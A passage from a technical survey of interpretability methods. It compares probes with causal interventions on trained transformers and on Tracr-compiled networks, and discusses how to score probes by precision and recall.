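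To find this out without knowing the answer beforehand, they draw a graph in which each input is a point. Two inputs are connected if swapping in both directions gives the predicted outputs. They then search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it. In the logic task, "o₁ and o₂" was false throughout one group and true throughout the other. This suggested that it was a missing variable, and repeating the procedure recovered the whole formula.

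They applied the same procedure to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which had to answer questions about ten statements such as who filled a cup with what. They hypothesized that the model looks up the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent with this hypothesis, mainly those with questions about the first three statements and the last. A classifier based on position picked out inputs on which the hypothesis had an IIA of 90%, and one based on features from a sparse autoencoder raised this to 98%. Earlier researchers had already noticed from the curve of scores that the hypothesis fit the middle statements poorly. The procedure also gave a rule for predicting where the explanation will work.

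A combined causal model makes such a division part of the hypothesis. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* assigns each input to one of several causal models, and only that model's intermediate variables are active for it. For a network adding X, Y and Z, the combined model might compute X + Y first for some inputs and Y + Z first for others. It can also assign inputs to a trivial model that computes the full sum directly, with no intermediate variables. The strength of the hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to the nontrivial models. To trade strength against IIA, a researcher sets the IIA that the hypothesis must reach, and a greedy search assigns as many inputs as it can to the nontrivial models.

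The experiments used GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. DAS could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum by layer 11. Between those layers, no informative model fitted every input. The trivial model scored perfectly at every layer, even where the numbers were still separate. This is another case of the entailment problem, since a subspace large enough to carry all three numbers also carries their sum.

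On a second task, with short logical expressions, single models could explain at most about half of the inputs with perfect IIA, while one combination of models reached 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was lowered to 0.8, every model covered all the inputs, so a threshold that might seem high enough no longer separated the hypotheses. The gains at the strict threshold are partly due to the method, because a combination has more freedom than its members and the search chose how to divide the inputs among the models using the same swaps that it then scored. There are only 64 possible expressions, so no new inputs were left for testing the division.

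A high score within a group can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues trained a variant of DAS to find a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city, but it reached an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data. Their procedure found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer unchanged, and a swap that did nothing would also leave it unchanged. They conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general. In the logic task, the group where "o₁ and o₂" is false is more informative, because swaps within it should often change the output, and they do.

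## Experiments on trained networks whose task is known

A researcher who trains a small network on a task they designed knows which quantities would help solve it and can compute their values for every input. This leaves less guesswork than in the experiments on BERT and GPT-2. But training determines how the network solves the task, so the researcher still has to infer which of these quantities it uses.

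### Training on data where a property cannot help

A researcher can sometimes guarantee that a property is useless for a task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large dataset they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense is constant in these pairs, so it can't help a network tell the three labels apart. They built similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on random samples of the same size from the full dataset.

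The table shows probe accuracies in per cent (guessing would give 50) for one of these networks, an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its activations.

| Property | Initial word vectors | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | pretrained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Tense | random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | pretrained | 79.5 | 78.8 |
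| Number of the subject | random | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | pretrained | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Number of the object | random | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference to probe accuracy, and the largest gap for any network was 2.6 points. Much of the accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, which contain grammatical information before the main training begins. Even with random initial vectors, the probes did better than guessing. They couldn't have done this by memorising words, because the words that marked the property in the probe's training data did not appear in its test data.

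Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with automatic rules that agreed with an established set of labels only 88–89% of the time, so the "constant" property probably varied a little. They also ran a synthetic task without this problem. Each input is a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the answer depends only on whether the strings begin with the same letter. They inserted a c into half of the strings at random, so it didn't help predict the answer, yet a probe on the LSTM's final activation detected it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller LSTMs, although their accuracy on the task was the same. A network with spare capacity apparently keeps information it doesn't need, since nothing in the training removes it.

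### Probing for an alternative world

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, used a known data-generating process to separate what a language model has learned from what the probe learns. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on a million records of a robot moving around an 8 × 8 grid. Each record contains the initial grid, the final grid and a program of 6 to 10 actions, such as "move" or "turn right". The intermediate grids never appear in the text. Probes then predicted the robot's state after each action: its position, its direction and whether it was facing a rock.

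The activations also carry the initial grid and the actions so far, so a strong probe could simulate the robot from these alone. As a control, Jin and Rinard trained the same kind of probe, on the same model, to predict the robot's states in an alternative world where "turn right" means turn left, "turn left" means move, and "move" means turn right. A probe that simulates the robot from the raw text should be equally accurate in both worlds. If the probe for the real world is more accurate, the model's training must have contributed to that accuracy.

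Write acc(M₀, M₁) for the accuracy of a probe for the states of world M₁ on a model trained on text from world M₀. With M for the real world and M′ for the alternative, the contribution of the model's training is

$$E = \mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M', M)$$

Measuring E directly would require a second language model, trained on M′. Jin and Rinard instead measured acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), which needs only a second probe. As long as acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M), this difference can't exceed E, so if it is positive, E is too. They argue that the condition holds because the two worlds are symmetric as learning problems. The symmetry is exact when two actions swap meanings and only approximate when three rotate meanings, but swapping "move" and "turn left" gave nearly identical results.

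The difference was positive for both linear and nonlinear probes, and it changed the ranking of the results. For states after 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions, which never appear in the training records, a probe with two hidden layers scored about 58%, only about 7 points higher than for the alternative world. For states after 6 to 10 actions, the same kind of probe scored about 51%, but its margin was about 15 points, so the 58% score was weaker evidence that the model had learned anything.

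The result depends on the choice of alternative. When only "turn left" and "turn right" traded meanings, the difference stayed close to zero. Under the swapped meanings, the robot's path is usually a mirror image of its real path, so a probe that can read one can read the other. Jin and Rinard therefore treat a null result from a single alternative as uninformative.

This control is stricter than Hewitt and Liang's random labels, because the alternative labels follow a rule about as complicated as the real one. It is also harder to apply to other tasks, where a comparable alternative rule may be hard to define. For example, nobody can say what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb. Like the earlier controls, it can show that training made the robot's states easier to read, but not that the model uses them.

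### Circuit probing and modular arithmetic

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) compared several methods on one-layer transformers trained to do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It introduced one of these methods, circuit probing, which looks for weights in the network that already sort inputs by the variable. An ordinary probe instead adds a classifier to the network.

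It takes one attention or MLP block, freezes its weights and learns a mask that keeps or deletes each neuron. The remaining neurons should produce similar output vectors for inputs with the same value of the variable and dissimilar ones otherwise. In slightly simplified notation, the mask m minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{\sum_{j:\,y_j=y_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}} \;+\; \lambda\sum_{r} m_r$$

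Here $y_i$ is the variable's value on input i, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the masked block's outputs on inputs i and j, and $m_r$ is 1 if neuron r is kept and 0 if it is removed. The second term favours small circuits.

Lepori and colleagues then test the circuit by storing one of its output vectors for each value of the variable, assigning each new input to the value whose vector is nearest, and measuring the accuracy. They also delete the circuit from the network and measure how well the network still does its task.

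Their first network computes a² − b² modulo 113. It could do this by finding a² and −b² and adding them, or by multiplying a + b by a − b. These are the results after the attention block, in per cent:

| Method | Score | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | accuracy | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonlinear probe | accuracy | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit probing | accuracy | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
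| Boundless DAS | IIA | 98 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Erasure with LEACE | task accuracy afterwards | 1.8 | 1.8 | 35.3 | 35.2 |

The first four methods all indicate that the network computes the squares. Further training supported this, because the network learned to output a² faster than a fresh network did, and a + b more slowly. The erasure result is harder to interpret, because erasing a + b reduced the network's accuracy by almost two thirds, although no probe could find a + b in its activations. This may be because LEACE can remove up to 112 dimensions for a variable with 113 values, and these activations have only 128.

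The second network performs two tasks, and a token in the input indicates which one. Every input contains three numbers, a, b and c. Task 1 depends on a modulo 29 and b modulo 31, and task 2 depends on a modulo 29 and c modulo 23, so c is irrelevant to task 1 and b to task 2. For each task, linear probes and circuit probing found only the two relevant variables, while the nonlinear probe also found the irrelevant one. DAS confirmed the relevant variables, with IIA of 93% or 94%, but it couldn't test the irrelevant one, because no causal model of the task predicts that changing it would change the answer.

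Gradient-based edits failed on this network. Lepori and colleagues edited activations until the nonlinear probe read a different value, which succeeded every time. But the edits damaged the activations, and the network's answer changed nearly every time, even when the edit targeted the irrelevant variable. It changed to the predicted answer in at most 3% of cases.

Deleting circuits was more selective than erasing variables with LEACE, though the separation was far from clean. Without the circuit for b, the network scored 3.2% on task 1, which needs b, and 28.1% on task 2, which doesn't. Without the circuit for c, it scored 48% on task 1 and 4.8% on task 2. After LEACE erased either variable, the network scored less than 5% on both tasks.

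The linear probe made no mistakes on the first two networks, but the third shows that this was partly luck. The third network computes a² + b modulo 113, so it needs a² but not b². Linear and nonlinear probes both still decoded b² with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing scored 54.9% for b², close to its floor of 50%. The floor is this high because b and 113 − b have the same square. The classifier stores one example of each square, so a circuit that only identifies b will be right about half the time.

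The linear probe probably succeeds because the network gives each of the 113 numbers its own vector of 128 coordinates. That is enough coordinates for a linear probe to learn a separate answer for each number, just as it can learn a random label for each word in Hewitt and Liang's control task. The probe would presumably have decoded b³ as well. For the same reason, the linear probe's perfect score for a² on the first network was weak evidence that the network squares anything. Restricting a probe to linear functions prevented a false positive in the second network but not in the third.

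The third experiment also followed the network through training. The network memorised its training examples early and generalised only much later, a pattern known as grokking. The linear probe decoded a² almost perfectly from near the start, when the network could not yet solve new examples. Circuit probing's accuracy rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, while the network's accuracy on new examples became nearly perfect only around epoch 17,500. DAS also showed a² becoming more important during training and never found a causal role for b². Erasure with LEACE wrongly suggested that the network depended on both squares from the beginning.

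Choosing which neurons to keep can create a new function, so a mask could compute the variable itself, as a strong probe can. The low scores for b², and for a² early in training, suggest that this did not happen here. Deleting the "circuit" for b² destroyed the network's performance even though that circuit didn't compute b², so deletion is weak evidence unless the circuit first passes the accuracy test.

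Lepori and colleagues also warn that failing to find a circuit is not evidence that a real model lacks the computation. In GPT-2 Small, they found a circuit in the attention block of layer 6 (counting from 0). Deleting it damaged subject–verb agreement, while deleting random sets of neurons of the same size did not. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, no single circuit had much effect on agreement, possibly because several blocks compute the subject's number redundantly.

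### Quotients that the output does not read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to convert numbers to other bases, one digit at a time. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the network has to output

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and the answer is 15. Three networks averaged 99.83% on combinations of numbers and bases that they had not seen in training.

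The formula suggests that a network might compute $B^D$, then the quotient, then the rounded quotient. Linear probes could read all of these:

| Quantity | Best location | R², trained network | R², regression on N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | position of D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Quotient | position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Rounded quotient | position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
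| Answer | output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The last column rules out the explanation that the quantities are simple linear functions of the inputs. But probes on networks with random weights already achieved much of the accuracy. For the quotients at the position of D, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect score. This may be partly because the probing data contained only ten different bases, and the cross-validation put the same combinations of B and D in the training and test folds. A probe could therefore learn the value of $B^D$ for each combination from whatever information about the input tokens a random network passes along.

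Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the position of D. Attention reads another position through two sets of vectors computed there, keys and values. Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values from the position of D with those from a donor run, at every layer but only for the output positions. The donor input differed from the original in exactly one of N, B and D.

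Suppose the original input is N = 255, B = 16, D = 1 and the donor differs only in having N = 100. The donor's quotient is 6.25, so if the output positions read the quotient from the position of D, the answer should change from 15 to 6. Across the test inputs, donors that differed in N or in B never changed the answer. When the donor differed in D, the network gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore read the digit position D from this location and do not use the quotient.

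This is an unusually complete test of one location. D is the last token before the output, so no earlier position could hold a quotient that depends on it, and everything the position of D contributes to the answer passes through the route that the experimenters swapped. They leave open whether the network computes a quotient elsewhere. A search for a sparse circuit found that N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes, and the network may well compute the quotient there, but the experimenters did not analyze that last stage.

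Darade and Thorat offer a possible explanation for why a quotient can be decoded where the network does not use it. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the weights that produce the answer at the output may produce related quantities elsewhere. The vision transformers in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* are consistent with this explanation. In their final layers, a probe can read the number of objects even from background patches, although attention no longer seems to carry that information to the token that determines the answer.

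A study of bracket sequences shows how hard it is to be sure that a network does not use a variable. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Probes could read the depth (how many brackets are open) and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure.

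On harder versions of the task, blocking attention from the closing position to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. Erasing the probe's depth directions had no effect, although the probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Erasing a few distance directions had almost no effect, less than erasing random ones.

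When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where attention goes, they found that the depth and distance directions help direct it to the matching bracket. So these aren't the two clear false alarms they appear to be. The network apparently uses the directions when they are present, but can do without them. The erasures show that the directions aren't necessary, but not that the network doesn't use them.

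### A probe with the wrong target

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite error. A twelve-layer transformer reads short programs with 16 assignments, such as "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j", and must then give the value of one variable. To find w, it must follow the chain from w to j to k to 2. The program also contains other chains as distractors. The transformer answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

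To test whether the network executes the program line by line and updates a record of every variable, Wu and colleagues trained linear probes at the end of each line to predict the values of all 26 possible variables. Probes at the best layer gave the right value for 30.87% of the variables that had one, and got the complete record right in only 8.90% of cases. The second figure may overstate the probes' ability, because only one variable has a value after the first line, and these easy cases make up 6.25% of the total if every line counts equally.

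The experimenters easily traced the information with interventions. They changed the digit at the start of the chain, recorded the activations, and copied them one location at a time into a run on the original program. When the copied activation carried the digit, the network output the new digit. For most programs, the digit appeared first at the right-hand side of "k=2", then of "j=k", then of "w=j", and reached the final token in the last layers. Particular attention heads in layers 6 to 9 carried it from one link of the chain to the next.

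Wu and colleagues conclude that the network tracks only the assignments it needs. If so, the probes' failure was a correct result, because the network did not contain the complete record, at least not in linear form. The error was in the choice of which variable to probe for and where.

A later step in the same study supports this reading. Linear classifiers applied to the right-hand sides of the assignments identified 10 principal components that predict the digit and 26 that predict the variable's name. Swapping only those components between programs had the predicted effect 92.17% of the time for digits and 87.08% for names. Linear probes could therefore find variables the network uses when they were given the right target and applied at the right location.

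The network also kept a shortcut from early in training, when it learned to output the digit on the first line. That digit is often correct because long chains tend to start there. When the answer is on the first line, the digit usually goes straight to the final token in the first layers instead of traveling along the chain. A probe for the digit at a middle link could therefore be unfaithful for these programs even if it is faithful for most others.

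### A program as the hypothesis

The binary-increment study by Lu and colleagues begins with a complete program for the task and tests whether a trained network follows it. The task is to add 1 to a binary number. Their program is in B-RASP, a version of the RASP programming language that allows only true and false values, and it computes three variables for each output position k:

$$\mathrm{bit}_k = b_k, \qquad \mathrm{carry}_k = b_{k+1} \wedge \dots \wedge b_n, \qquad \mathrm{out}_k = \mathrm{bit}_k \oplus \mathrm{carry}_k$$

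The carry is 1 if every lower bit is 1, and ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For example, adding 1 to 1011 gives 1100. At the second position from the left, the bit is 0 and both lower bits are 1, so the carry and the output are both 1.

Each step of the program corresponds to a part of a two-layer transformer, so the program also predicts where each variable should appear. These are the DAS scores for 16-bit numbers, where chance is 0.5:

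| Location | Bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, attention | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, MLP | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Layer 2, attention | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Layer 2, MLP | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Each variable scored highest where the program predicted. The best scores stayed at 0.95 or above for numbers of 8 to 24 bits. DAS swapped a single direction in these experiments, and it scored at chance for all three variables on an untrained network, so an over-flexible map is unlikely to explain the high scores.

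In the same study, linear probes reached at least 97% accuracy for every variable, but swapping along the probes' directions gave an IIA of only 0.68 to 0.82. The probes decode variables that the network uses, but their directions differ from the ones that carry those variables. A probe that reads y along (1, −1) when the network wrote it along (1, 0) would fail in this way. For the carry, the probe accuracy may also be less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing the more likely value at each position would be right about 94% of the time on random 16-bit numbers.

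The results over training resembled those in Lepori and colleagues' third experiment. The network memorised its training data by about step 1,800, while IIA stayed near chance. Between steps 12,500 and 18,600, IIA rose above 0.95, first for the bit, then the carry, then the output, and accuracy on new numbers rose over the same period.

The wrong-program control appears to test only the last step. Lu and colleagues replaced ⊕ in that step with AND or OR, and the score for the output bit fell to 0.52 and 0.54. The scores for the bit and the carry stayed at 0.98 and 0.96, which they attribute to changing only the last equation. But IIA compares the network's final output after each swap with the program's prediction. If the carry is 1 and a swap sets the bit to 1, the network outputs 0, while the AND program predicts 1. The wrong program should therefore have lowered these two scores as well.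 Since it didn't, Lu and colleagues probably scored the bit and the carry in some other way.

### What a known task leaves open

Knowing the task is most useful for catching a probe's false positives. Computing a² + b doesn't require b², and comparing the first letters of two strings doesn't require a random letter c. If a probe finds either one, researchers can tell without a second method that it found something the task doesn't require.

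Probes are harder to check on variables that the network might need. The evidence that the digit-extraction network ignores the quotient at one position, or that the increment network uses a carry, comes from interventions, which can also give misleading results. When a probe and an intervention disagree about such a variable, knowing the task isn't enough to tell which is right.

Networks with the same architecture can also learn to do the same task in different ways. Sharma and colleagues trained four copies of a small transformer on template sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, and all four were more than 99% accurate. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the last layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of them, but not in the fourth. A researcher who had studied only one of those three would have had good evidence for an explanation that is wrong for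 the fourth.

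## How Tracr turns a program into a transformer, and what a probe finds in it

Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which variables the network uses. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) proposed using compiled transformers to test interpretability methods, including classifier probes.

### The RASP language

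Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language designed so that each operation corresponds to part of a transformer (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021, *Thinking Like Transformers*). A program starts from two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on). Every step produces either another sequence of the same length or a pattern that specifies which positions each position attends to.

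Elementwise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, on the input "xacx", the test `tokens == "x"` gives 1, 0, 0, 1.

Two operations, select and aggregate, move information between positions, and together they correspond to an attention head. Select compares a key at one position with a query at another and records, for each query, which positions pass the comparison. Aggregate then averages a sequence over the selected positions. Another operation counts the selected positions. If each position in "hello" selects the positions with the same letter, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

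RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. (A later language and compiler, *ALTA*, adds loops.)

Lindner and colleagues' main example is a program called `frac_prevs`. At each position it computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

| Line of the program | Result on "xacx" |
|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | each position selects itself and all earlier ones |
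| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

At the third position, for example, one of the three tokens so far is "x". Weiss and colleagues had used the same calculation to check whether brackets are balanced. They subtracted the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones. The string is balanced if the difference never goes below zero and ends at zero.

Programs like this may also describe some trained networks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted RASP programs from small trained transformers. They often recovered a simple program when the transformer could also handle inputs longer than those it was trained on.

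### From the program to the weights

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph with a node for each operation. In `frac_prevs`, `tokens` leads to `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` lead to the output.
2. It works out which values each node can take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite.
3. It translates each node separately into a piece of a transformer, using a library of hand-designed blocks. Elementwise operations become MLPs, many of which act as lookup tables. Each select and aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
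4. It assigns the pieces to layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on. The method is a heuristic, and the result can have more layers than necessary.
5. It builds the residual stream by giving each variable its own subspace.
6. It converts everything into ordinary weight matrices.

None of these steps involves training.

Step 5 matters most for probing. The subspaces are orthogonal, and Tracr reserves each one for its variable in every layer. DeepMind's documentation describes them as separate chunks of the vector, so one variable might occupy the first five coordinates and another the next five. Within its chunk, a categorical variable has one coordinate for each possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 elsewhere. A numerical variable has one coordinate, which holds the number. Since no other variable can overwrite a chunk, every value the network computes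 stays in the residual stream until the end.

The residual stream of the compiled `frac_prevs` network has 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the inputs: the token, the position and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and both start at 0.

### Running the compiled network

Tracr's networks begin with an attention layer even when the program doesn't need one, and here that layer does nothing. The first MLP reads the token and writes a 1 to the `is_x` coordinate wherever the token is "x". The second attention layer computes the fraction and writes it to the `frac_prevs` coordinate. The second MLP does nothing, and the output is the value of `frac_prevs`.

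The second attention layer also relies on a special start token that precedes every input. Attention weights always add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. When the program selects no position, the head attends to the start token instead. Position j gives position i the score

$$s_{ji} = 100\,[\,i \le j\,] + 50\,[\,i \text{ is the start token}\,]$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The start token has no index, so its score is 50. The attention weights are proportional to $e^{s}$. At the "a" in "xacx", the first "x" and the "a" itself both score 100, so each gets a weight of almost exactly ½. The start token's weight is smaller by a factor of $e^{50}$, and the later positions get even less. The head therefore averages 1 and 0, and the result is ½.

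### Decodable and used, layer by layer

Because the construction is public, anyone can work out what a probe would find in this network and what the later layers read. The remaining results for `frac_prevs` are derived this way, and Lindner and colleagues did not report them as experiments.

Because some layers do nothing, there are only three distinct points to probe. A variable counts as used if a later layer reads it from its own subspace and the output depends on it.

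| Variable | Where | Decodable | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | before the first MLP | yes | yes |
| Token | after the first MLP | yes | no |
| Token | after the second attention layer | yes | no |
| Position | before the first MLP | yes | yes |
| Position | after the first MLP | yes | yes |
| Position | after the second attention layer | yes | no |
| `is_x` | before the first MLP | yes | no |
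| `is_x` | after the first MLP | yes | yes |
| `is_x` | after the second attention layer | yes | no |
| `frac_prevs` | before the first MLP | partly | no |
| `frac_prevs` | after the first MLP | partly | no |
| `frac_prevs` | after the second attention layer | yes | yes |

A probe for `is_x` succeeds before the network has computed `is_x`, because the token embedding already has a coordinate, `tokens:x`, that is 1 for "x" and 0 for everything else. This is a false alarm if the researcher's target is the program's variable, whose own coordinate is still 0 everywhere, but not if the target is the fact that the token is "x". The network does use that fact, because the first MLP reads `tokens:x`. In the table, which follows the program's variables, this counts as use of the token.

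After the first MLP, a probe can still identify the token perfectly, which wrongly suggests that later layers use the letter's identity. The start token is an exception, because the second attention layer has to recognise it.

The partial results for `frac_prevs` come from guessing. Suppose the inputs are random strings of four letters, each equally likely to be a, b, c or x. At the first position, the fraction is simply 1 if the token is "x" and 0 if not. At later positions, the current token still accounts for part of the fraction. A linear probe that sees only the token and its position therefore gets

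$$R^2 = \tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14\right) \approx 0.52$$

A nonlinear probe can give the token less weight at later positions and reach a score of 0.68. No information from earlier positions has reached the location yet, though either score could be mistaken for evidence of a partly formed variable.

Lindner and colleagues' second example is a program that sorts a list of distinct numbers. The compiled network's first attention layer and first MLP count how many numbers are smaller than each number, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. The second attention layer then reads the tokens again and moves each number to its place. A linear probe for the token would be perfect after the first MLP in the networks from both examples, but only the sorting network uses the token after that point.

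### Editing the compiled network

Edits at the "a" in "xacx" confirm the entries in the table:

| Edit at the "a" | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Change the token to "x" before the first MLP | 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 |
| Change the token to "x" after the first MLP | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Set `is_x` to 1 after the first MLP | 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 |
| Set `is_x` to 1 after the second attention layer | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
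| Change the token to the start token after the first MLP | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Changing the token affects the output only if the edit comes before the first MLP. After that, the network depends on `is_x`, and setting it to 1 makes the network count the "a" as an "x". Once the second attention layer has computed the fraction, changing `is_x` has no effect either.

The last edit in the table shows that the token subspace still has some effect after the first MLP. Giving the "a" the start token's mark raises its attention score from 100 to 150 for itself and every later position. Those positions then attend almost entirely to the "a", where `is_x` is 0. A researcher who swapped token subspaces at random, including the start token's, would sometimes see an effect and might conclude that the network still uses the letters' identities.

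Erasure gives a more misleading result. Suppose a researcher using amnesic probing fits LEACE on random strings to erase the letter from the activations after the first MLP. LEACE makes the average activation the same for every letter. Because `is_x` never varies for a given letter, this sets it to ¼, its overall average, at every position, and the output becomes ¼ everywhere. The researcher would see the network fail and conclude that it uses the letter at this point, although swapping one letter's token subspace for another's has no effect. The conclusion is true in the weak sense that `is_x` is information about the letter, but the erasure can't show which of the two subspaces the later layers read.

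### A probe that reads both copies

After the first MLP, `tokens:x` and `is_x` contain the same number at every letter. As in the earlier example with a = b, an L2-regularised linear probe splits its weight equally between them, although the network reads only `is_x`. If all four letters are equally common and the penalty is very small, a ridge probe for `is_x` works out as

$$\hat{y} = \tfrac17 + \tfrac37\,t_x + \tfrac37\,\mathrm{is\_x} - \tfrac17\,(t_a + t_b + t_c)$$

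where $t_x$ is the `tokens:x` coordinate and $t_a$, $t_b$ and $t_c$ are the coordinates for the other letters. The probe outputs exactly 1 for "x" and exactly 0 for any other letter.

The two copies disagree only after an edit. If a researcher sets `is_x` to 1 at the "a", the network treats the "a" as an "x", but the probe outputs only 3/7. If the researcher instead changes the token to "x" and leaves `is_x` at 0, the network doesn't count it as an "x", but the probe outputs 4/7. With a threshold of ½, the probe is wrong both times because its result matches the token rather than `is_x`, the variable the network uses.

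An interchange intervention along the probe's direction would not reveal the problem. Copying the component along this direction from an "x" to the "a" raises `tokens:x` by 1 and lowers each of the other three letter coordinates by 1/3. These changes don't affect the output, but the copy also raises `is_x` by 1, which produces the correct new output. The same holds for every pair of letters, so the probe's direction would have an IIA of 1.

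A high IIA can therefore show that editing along a probe's direction controls the variable, without showing that the probe reads it from the right coordinate or subspace. A stricter test is to edit `is_x` alone and check whether the probe's output changes. This is easy in a compiled network because the researcher knows which coordinate to edit. In a trained network, finding that coordinate or subspace is usually the aim of the experiment.

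### Turning the table into a score

The table suggests a general procedure for scoring a probing method. The researcher compiles a program, trains a probe for every variable at every distinct point in the network, and chooses a threshold above which a probe counts as successful. Each pair of a variable and a point then gives one of four results:

| | Network uses the variable there | Network does not use it there |
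|---|---|---|
| Probe succeeds | hit | false alarm |
| Probe fails | miss | correct rejection |

Two ratios summarise the results:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

Precision is the share of the probe's successes that correspond to real use. Recall is the share of real uses that the probe finds.

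The `frac_prevs` table has 12 pairs. The network uses the variable in five of them, and a good linear probe decodes it perfectly in ten. With a strict threshold, the probe gets five hits, five false alarms and no misses, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. If an R² of 0.5 is enough to count as success, the two partial results for `frac_prevs` also become false alarms, and precision falls to 5/12, or about 0.42.

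Better training would not fix this, because a probe that finds every variable present will also find the ones the network has finished with. Number the points from 1 to L. If variable V first appears at point $w_V$ and the last point at which the network still uses it is $r_V$, the precision of such a probe is at most

$$\frac{\sum_V (r_V - w_V + 1)}{\sum_V (L - w_V + 1)}$$

For `frac_prevs` this is 5/9, and the early success on `is_x` lowers it to 5/10. The limit generally falls as programs get longer, unless later steps keep reading the early variables. Tracr exaggerates the problem because it never clears or reuses a subspace, whereas trained networks probably do at least sometimes.

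High recall, on the other hand, is almost guaranteed, because every variable has its own subspace and a simple encoding that a linear probe with enough data should find. A probe can still miss a variable if its target has the wrong form. For instance, after the second attention layer, a linear classifier can't reliably tell whether the fraction is exactly ½, because ½ lies between other possible values. A probing method that rarely misses a variable in a Tracr network could still miss many in a trained network that stores them nonlinearly or spreads them over several positions.

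#### Decoys

A fuller test would also include decoy variables, properties of the input that the program never computes. There are seven ways to divide the letters a, b, c and x into two groups, and `is_x` is one of them. A linear probe can decode all seven perfectly at every point, because it can learn a separate weight for each letter. Using the other six as decoys adds 18 false alarms and lowers precision from 5/10 to 5/28.

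A precision score can change with the choice of decoys even when the network stays the same, so it means little unless the researcher names them. It would be clearer to report the false alarm rate on decoys separately from the score on the program's own variables.

Some decoys can also test whether the probe computes the property itself. One example is the property that the letter is "a" or "b" at an even position, or "c" or "x" at an odd one. A linear probe on the token and position can't do better than chance on it, but a small nonlinear probe can compute it from the same activation. A false alarm on this decoy would be evidence that the probe has too much capacity, much like a high score on Hewitt and Liang's control task.

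A third kind of decoy is a variable that the network computes but doesn't use. Tracr makes these harder to create because it builds its graph backwards from the output and leaves out any operation the output doesn't depend on. To keep such a variable, the researcher would have to feed it into a later step that gives the same result whatever the variable's value, such as a lookup table whose outputs are all the same.

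#### Rotating the activations

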